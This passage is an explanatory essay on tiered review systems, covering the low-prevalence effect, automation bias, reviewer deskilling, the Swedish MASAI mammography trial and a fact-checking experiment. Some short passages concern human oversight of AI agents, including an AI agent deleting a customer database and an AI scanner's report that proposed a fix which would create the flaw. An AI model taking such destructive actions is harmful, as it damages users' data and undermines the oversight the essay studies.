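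Laboratory volunteers may get into the habit of pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that this explains the effect in some circumstances. It is a less likely explanation for doctors writing reports on real patients. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied such doctors in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in a single session.

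| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the test session found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed during normal work, so those cancers were clearly visible. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, which would make the real effect larger than the measured one. But people may also try harder when they know researchers are testing them.

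*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from other things about as well as when targets were common. The effect was not reliably smaller in professionals than in beginners. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

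*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an exception, a medical search task in which participants missed rare abnormalities no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

The rarity of each kind of harm may matter, as well as the rarity of harm overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A moderator who sees threats every day could similarly overlook an unusual kind of fraud.

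### What rarity does to a cascade

In the 100,000-case example, the first check raises the share of harmful cases from 0.1% to 1.9%, which should make the expert more alert than if they reviewed everything. But 1.9% is still low. Suppose the expert's 90% recall came from a test in which half the cases were harmful, and their recall in daily work is only 70%. The system would then catch about 67 of the 100 harmful cases instead of 86. A company should therefore measure its experts' recall during normal work, as Evans and colleagues did.

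Random audits of cleared cases are even more vulnerable because only about 1 in 19,000 cleared cases is harmful. An expert who has found nothing in hundreds of such cases may overlook a harmful one, which would make the first check look better than it is.

Asking several people to review each case doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained the target. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of these rare targets. If three people each miss 55% of harmful cases independently, a majority vote misses 57%. If they each miss 30%, the vote misses only 22%. When misses are common, letting any one reviewer flag a case is safer, although it produces more false alarms.

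### Do planted cases keep reviewers alert?

Planted cases, which airports use to train and test their staff, may also make people expect to find something. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 images with a T to a series of 250, and showing the students afterwards where each T was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. They also searched longer before giving up, and false alarms remained rare.

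In a later experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When most of the planted letters were the same, planting mainly helped students find that letter. Planted cases may therefore do little to help experts spot kinds of harm that the cases don't resemble, and could draw attention away from those harms.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with planted cases than with two people checking each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven possible remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Both effects would be expected if planted cases mainly make people more willing to say "yes."

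Planted cases also take up the expert's time. To raise the share of harmful cases in the expert's queue from 1.9% to 10%, the company would have to add about 460 planted cases to the existing 5,090. If the expert was already busy 80% of the time, the added cases would raise that to 87% and increase the average wait from 4 times the length of an average review to almost 7 times.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which may make people even more reluctant to report one. Telling reviewers about the harmful cases they missed is probably more useful than confirming every harmless one.

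### Following the score too much, or too little

An expert who sees the first check's score may rely on it instead of examining the case. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. People who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the scoring tool alone. They couldn't judge the tool's accuracy or their own. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

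These participants weren't judges, but experts can defer to a machine too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. This is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
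|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even occasional deference can undo much of the benefit of a second tier. Suppose the expert in the 100,000-case example accepts the first check's flag without thinking in 1 of 10 cases and reviews the rest normally. False alarms rise from about 50 to 544, and the system's precision drops from 63% to 14%.

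Experts can also underuse good advice. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI system's estimates of the chance that a chest X-ray showed various conditions. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the estimates too little weight relative to their own judgments and treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

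Expert reviewers often struggle to know when to trust the machine. Telling them to be more skeptical might lead them to accept fewer of its wrong outputs but reject more of its correct ones.

People may also overlook errors in AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. This doesn't prove that the physicians trusted the AI too much, since they might also have missed errors in a colleague's draft.

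### Judging the case before seeing the score

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice about meal ingredients. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but people tended to dislike the methods that worked best.

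In a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting a risk score. People did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate in any of them, including the one that asked for their own prediction first.

In a cascade, the expert knows that the first check flagged the case, even if the score is hidden. A company can mix unlabeled audit cases into the queue so that the expert can't assume every case is suspicious. But adding 1,000 audit cases would lower the share of harmful cases in the example's queue from 1.9% to 1.6%, which could slightly worsen the low-prevalence effect. Planted cases could make up for this.

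### When the expert gets the wrong information

Reviewers often receive flagged cases without the information needed to judge them. A moderator may see one message from a long argument, and someone supervising an AI agent may see a command but not the files it will delete. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists the patient's medical history improved their diagnoses, but giving them the AI's estimates did not. Caper, a system for AI agents, also gives its reviewer context by showing what a command has done.

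A report can give the expert too much information. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are far too long. He asks reporters to start with a few sentences, written by a person, about the problem and the harm it can do, then add a small program that demonstrates it and, if possible, a fix. Writing the introduction also tests whether the reporter understands the flaw.

A recent batch of reports shows how much such evidence can help. In November 2026, Stenberg described an email from Anthropic's automated scanner that listed 45 supposed security flaws in curl. Each came with a demonstration, and many came with a suggested fix. He passed them to the team over several days to avoid overwhelming it. The team's verdicts were:

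| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but only 5 were the kind of problem the scanner claimed. The last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A demonstration can prove that a bug exists without showing that it would ever harm anyone. Many of the bugs depended on unlikely combinations of settings, and recognizing this required people who knew how curl is used. The team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the number it confirmed.

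### When no one is responsible for the whole system

Dividing the work between tiers can leave each one relying on the other. The people who run the first check may accept more false alarms because they expect the experts to sort them out, while the experts may assume that the first check has already dealt with anything obvious.

Suppose the team that runs the first check in the 100,000-case example has to maximize its recall. It lowers the threshold, which raises recall from 95% to 97% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%. The experts now receive about 10,000 cases, and fewer than 1% are harmful. If the extra work and the lower share of harmful cases reduce the experts' recall from 90% to 85%, the whole system catches 82 harmful cases instead of 86. The first team has met its goal and the experts can reasonably blame their workload, so somebody needs to be responsible for the recall of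 the whole system.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies related to accountability for language models and found that authors often call for human oversight without specifying who should review the output, what evidence that person should have or whether they can overrule the system. An obvious remedy is to specify all three for each tier. It's unclear how much such rules would help, because the review also found that researchers had argued for most accountability measures without testing them.

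The expert's decision is also usually final. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments from SNAP, the US food assistance program. In one design, people reviewed the cases that AI flagged. This design was slightly more vulnerable to people failing to correct errors than to the AI missing them, because ordinary reviews could still find errors in unflagged cases, but flagged cases got no further review. When people were less reliable at making corrections, 24 jurisdictions reached the study's target, compared with 25 when the AI was less reliable.

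A second expert can check a random sample of the cases that the first expert dismissed. In the original 100,000-case example, the expert dismisses about 4,950 cases, of which 9 or 10 are harmful. A sample of 1,000 dismissed cases would have almost a 90% chance of including at least one harmful case, compared with 5% for 1,000 cases cleared by the first check. Finding misses therefore takes much less work among dismissed cases, but checking them gives no information about what the first check lets through.

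### Do experts lose their skills?

If the first check in a cascade settles the easy cases, beginners have fewer of them to learn from. Experienced reviewers may also get worse at finding what is suspicious if a machine points it out for them, which would make them less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies in the three months before and after its introduction:

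| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI's help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI's help | 734 | 25.3% |

The researchers suggest that the doctors found fewer adenomas when they worked without the AI because they had come to depend on it. The drop is more surprising because all 19 doctors were experienced.

Other explanations are possible. The doctors performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so they may have been tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed. The detection rate was lower in the second period even with AI's help, which suggests that something besides dependence on AI had changed. A stronger study would randomly give some doctors access to the AI and then compare how well both groups worked without it.

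The study also differs from a typical cascade, because the doctors examined every patient themselves with the AI's help. A content moderator who sees only flagged posts could lose different skills, such as knowing what ordinary posts look like.

The Polish results give little reason to think that experts will keep their skills just by doing some of their work without the machine. After AI was introduced, the doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without it. If they did lose some skill, that much practice didn't prevent it. Companies could at least test experts regularly without the machine to see whether their performance is declining.

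## Is tiered review better than giving every case the same review?

A company could give every case the same review in two ways. It could have an expert examine everything, which in the 100,000-case example catches 90 harmful cases instead of the 86 caught by tiering, but costs about 19 times as much. Or it could divide its experts' existing hours equally among all cases, so that each gets a shorter look. Tiering is worthwhile only if it works better than whichever of these the company can afford.

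### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of tiered and uniform review requires testing both on equally difficult cases. Meta's automatically approved code changes, for instance, caused few incidents partly because the system had picked safe ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by running both systems on the same cases or by assigning cases to them at random.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study that compared several review arrangements on the same cases. Radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output, so the researchers could work out what decisions each arrangement would have produced. Differences between cases therefore can't explain the results, but this design can't show how people would behave under another system. For example, a radiologist who knows that a scan is high-risk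 may examine it more carefully. Randomly assigning cases to arrangements captures such changes, though it usually requires many more cases.

The two systems should also use the same amount of expert time, or the researchers should at least report how much each used. If a tiered system catches more harm but has twice the staff, the extra staff may be the reason.

The researchers also need to find misses without relying on what either system flagged. Otherwise, a harmful case that a system clears never counts against it.

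### A trial with 106,000 women

MASAI, a Swedish trial, comes close to meeting these conditions. In Sweden's screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, so every case gets the same review. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to a tiered one that used AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the tiered procedure. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 but never cleared anyone by itself. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

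Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before turning on the marks. They were instructed to call back women with the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false. They called back only 39% of these women, so they didn't simply follow the AI.

The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Combined with the earlier figures, they give this comparison:

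| | Tiered, with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The tiered procedure found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The differences in cancers found and in recall are unlikely to be due to chance.

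The researchers measured workload in readings rather than hours. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated that the tiered procedure would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups. The saving would be smaller if checking the AI's marks slowed radiologists down.

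### Why cancers found between screenings reveal misses

*Interval cancers* are cancers found after a clear mammogram but before the next screening, often because the woman notices a lump. They are a good measure of misses because they can appear regardless of the AI's score or how many radiologists read the scan.

According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies of the same version of the AI found that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had the highest risk score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. A hospital that tested the AI only on cancers its radiologists had found would have greatly overestimated the AI's recall.

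Some interval cancers grow after the screening and others are invisible on a mammogram, so not every one is a mistake. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of unavoidable cases, but those cases still make a real improvement harder to detect. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the tiered group and 93 in the other group. If 20% to 30% of the 93 were visible earlier, or 19 to 28 cancers, the tiered procedure would have had to catch roughly half of those to produce the whole difference of 11.

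The tiered group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but this difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that the tiered procedure was not unacceptably worse, but not that it missed fewer cancers.

England launched a larger trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026, involving nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If a trial of that size compared interval cancers in two equal groups, and rates were similar to Sweden's, a 12% difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

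The recall figures are also uncertain. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. The tiered group therefore had 420 known cancers and the standard group had 355, although randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should have had similar numbers. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest were probably cancers that standard reading missed and that had not yet caused symptoms when the follow-up ended. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, its recall was only 62%. But some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

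Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests useful early detection. They also found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early-stage growth.

### Did the routing help, or the AI's marks?

In the trial's AI group, most scans had fewer readers, and the AI gave radiologists a risk score and showed them suspicious areas. The standard group had none of these changes, so the results don't show whether tiering is better than having two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help.

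Radiologists probably found more cancers because of the scores and marks. Removing the second reader from more than 90% of scans is unlikely to explain the increase. Lång and colleagues cite a review in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader did.

The scores may have helped by changing how carefully radiologists looked. In the first 80,000 women, about 1 in 14 scans with the highest score led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1 in 1,000 of the others. Lång and colleagues wanted radiologists who knew the scores to be more alert when reading high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on the rest. This approach makes use of the low-prevalence effect, and sorting cases by risk can provide this benefit even without marks.

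Other studies help separate the effects. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million scans. Where AI was used to set how many people read each scan, cancer detection was about the same as with standard reading, and the number of initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. Where AI only added marks or scores for radiologists to consult, detection was 31% higher, but this estimate comes from two studies and is too imprecise to rule out a small decrease.

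Most of the studies were simulations using old scans. In one, the AI cleared the lowest-scoring scans without a human reading them, and detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 scans, or about 6 fewer cancers among 14,772 scans. Detection can't rise in a simulation like this, because it removes some of the radiologists' past decisions without adding new ones. It therefore can't show whether radiologists would have found more cancers if they had fewer scans to read.

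*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) was one of the two studies of marks. Two radiologists still read every scan, but with AI support. According to Hernström and colleagues, detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000 women, up from 5.7 among women screened earlier. Women were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

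AI support can also make people miss more. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, so the size of the effect may differ there.

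In a later trial, Elías-Cabot and another team (2026) applied two procedures to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, no one read the scans that AI rated as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The tiered procedure reduced the workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also called back 15% more women. The tiered procedure again combined routing with AI support. A trial with four groups could separate their effects by testing both tiered and uniform reading with and without the AI's marks.

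A different Swedish trial is a cleaner test of escalation. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used AI to choose women for an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports the latest results in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. Among women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high for those who had the MRI as for those who didn't. Expert review was therefore very useful for high-risk cases that the ordinary check had cleared. The comparison doesn't show how much an MRI would have helped women with lower scores.

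### A direct comparison in fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated January 2026) compared tiered and uniform review using the same AI in both. Participants recruited online in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access and is much weaker than today's best models. The researchers adjusted its estimates so they were well calibrated.

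In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and could always see the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a 50% chance, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than a 33% chance or more than a 69% chance, people did worse than if they had followed it.

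This suggested a two-threshold system, with people judging only the statements in the middle. In the second stage, new participants judged statements under five different policies, including this one. These are the results, with the average human time spread over all statements, including those that the AI decided:

| Policy | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered, people see the AI's estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
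| Tiered, people don't see the individual estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People judge everything and see a simplified estimate | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People judge everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The tiered policies were more accurate than uniform review and used less than half as much human time. Showing people the AI's estimate for each uncertain statement raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An estimate close to 50% gives people little useful information.

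Even a statistical model that combined people's answers with the AI's estimates in the best way reached only 75.3%, so better communication between these people and this AI would have added very little to the tiered policy.

Uniform review did worse because people trusted their own judgment too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. If people weighed the AI's estimate correctly, they would do at least as well as the AI on average, and uniform review would be at least as accurate as tiering, though slower. Radiologists in breast screening may also trust their own judgment too much. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that a European screening program called back fewer women because of AI flags than because of radiologists' findings. This could be reasonable if the AI's flags were less reliable.

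The experiment is strong evidence for tiering when both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the reviewers are ordinary people. It is weaker evidence for tiering safety checks. The AI was wrong almost a third of the time at the edge of the range it decided alone. This was acceptable only because people did no better and a wrong answer had no serious consequences. Professional fact-checkers might also outperform the AI on more of the statements, leaving fewer for it to decide.

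### When uniform review is the better choice

Tiering depends on a first check that ranks cases well. In the first 80,000 women of the Swedish trial, the AI gave its highest score to 7% of the scans, which contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Giving a second reader a random 7% of the scans would have covered only about 7% of those cancers. By contrast, the lightweight detector that Google tested on web pages missed almost a third of the overlays when it was used to halve the better model's workload. When ranking is that poor, giving every case a shorter review may be better.

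Defenders of tiering can reply that a weak score is still useful for deciding how much review a case gets, as long as every case gets some. If the Swedish AI gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still had a chance to find it. Giving every case some review protects against unfamiliar kinds of harm, but it saves less work than letting the first check clear cases without further review.

Uniform expert review can also be worthwhile when a single miss would be intolerable. In the 100,000-case example, it is worth the money if a miss costs more than $210,000 and the expert stays as alert as under tiered review. The tiered system's recall is 95% of the expert's 90%, or 85.5%. If reviewing many more harmless cases lowers the expert's recall below that, uniform review will miss more than tiered review. The low-prevalence effect could easily cause such a drop.

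In the Swedish trial, two radiologists reading every scan still missed at least a quarter of the known cancers. When no miss is acceptable, a company should consider layered defence, in which any single check can stop a case. For some dangers, such as an AI agent deleting a customer database, making the action impossible may be better.

Tiering may not be worth setting up when there are few cases. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases, 10 of them harmful, and uses the same first check as in the larger example. To show with 95% confidence that the check missed no more than one harmful case, an expert would have to review about 78% of the cleared cases and find no misses. With the flagged cases, that makes almost 7,900 reviews, so the company might as well review all 10,000. Combining audits over several years or using planted cases would reduce this work but give weaker evidence.

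Another objection to tiering is that people may be owed equal treatment. Two people might submit equally honest claims for a welfare benefit, but one is paid immediately while the other waits a month for an investigation because people in similar circumstances have often made mistakes. The model may be accurate on average, but the second person still has to wait despite making an honest claim. Such burdens can fall repeatedly on the same group, as with the tax audits of Black Americans.

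One reply is that equal review doesn't produce equal results. If cancers are harder to see in some women, more of those women's cancers will be missed when every scan gets the same number of readers. An extra reader for risky scans could make the chance of a miss more equal. Gommers and colleagues report that the tiered procedure's higher recall was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. They couldn't compare ethnic groups because the trial didn't record ethnicity.

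This reply is most convincing when extra review helps the person concerned, as a second reading of a mammogram usually does. It is less convincing for tax audits and fraud investigations, where review is a burden. An agency could use tiering only for checks that people never notice and choose people at random for the burdensome ones. It would then find less fraud per investigation, which taxpayers might or might not accept.

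A company can also have an expert review every case but vary the order and the time spent. *When AI Is Not Enough* presents a mathematical model of this for radiology. AI sorts scans into suspected positives and suspected negatives, and radiologists review both. The model sets priorities based on how likely and how serious each kind of mistake is, and it limits how long patients wait, including those with suspected negatives. In numerical tests, this method did better than a widely used scheduling rule. Experts still decide every case and review urgent ones sooner, but the company needs enough of them to review everything.
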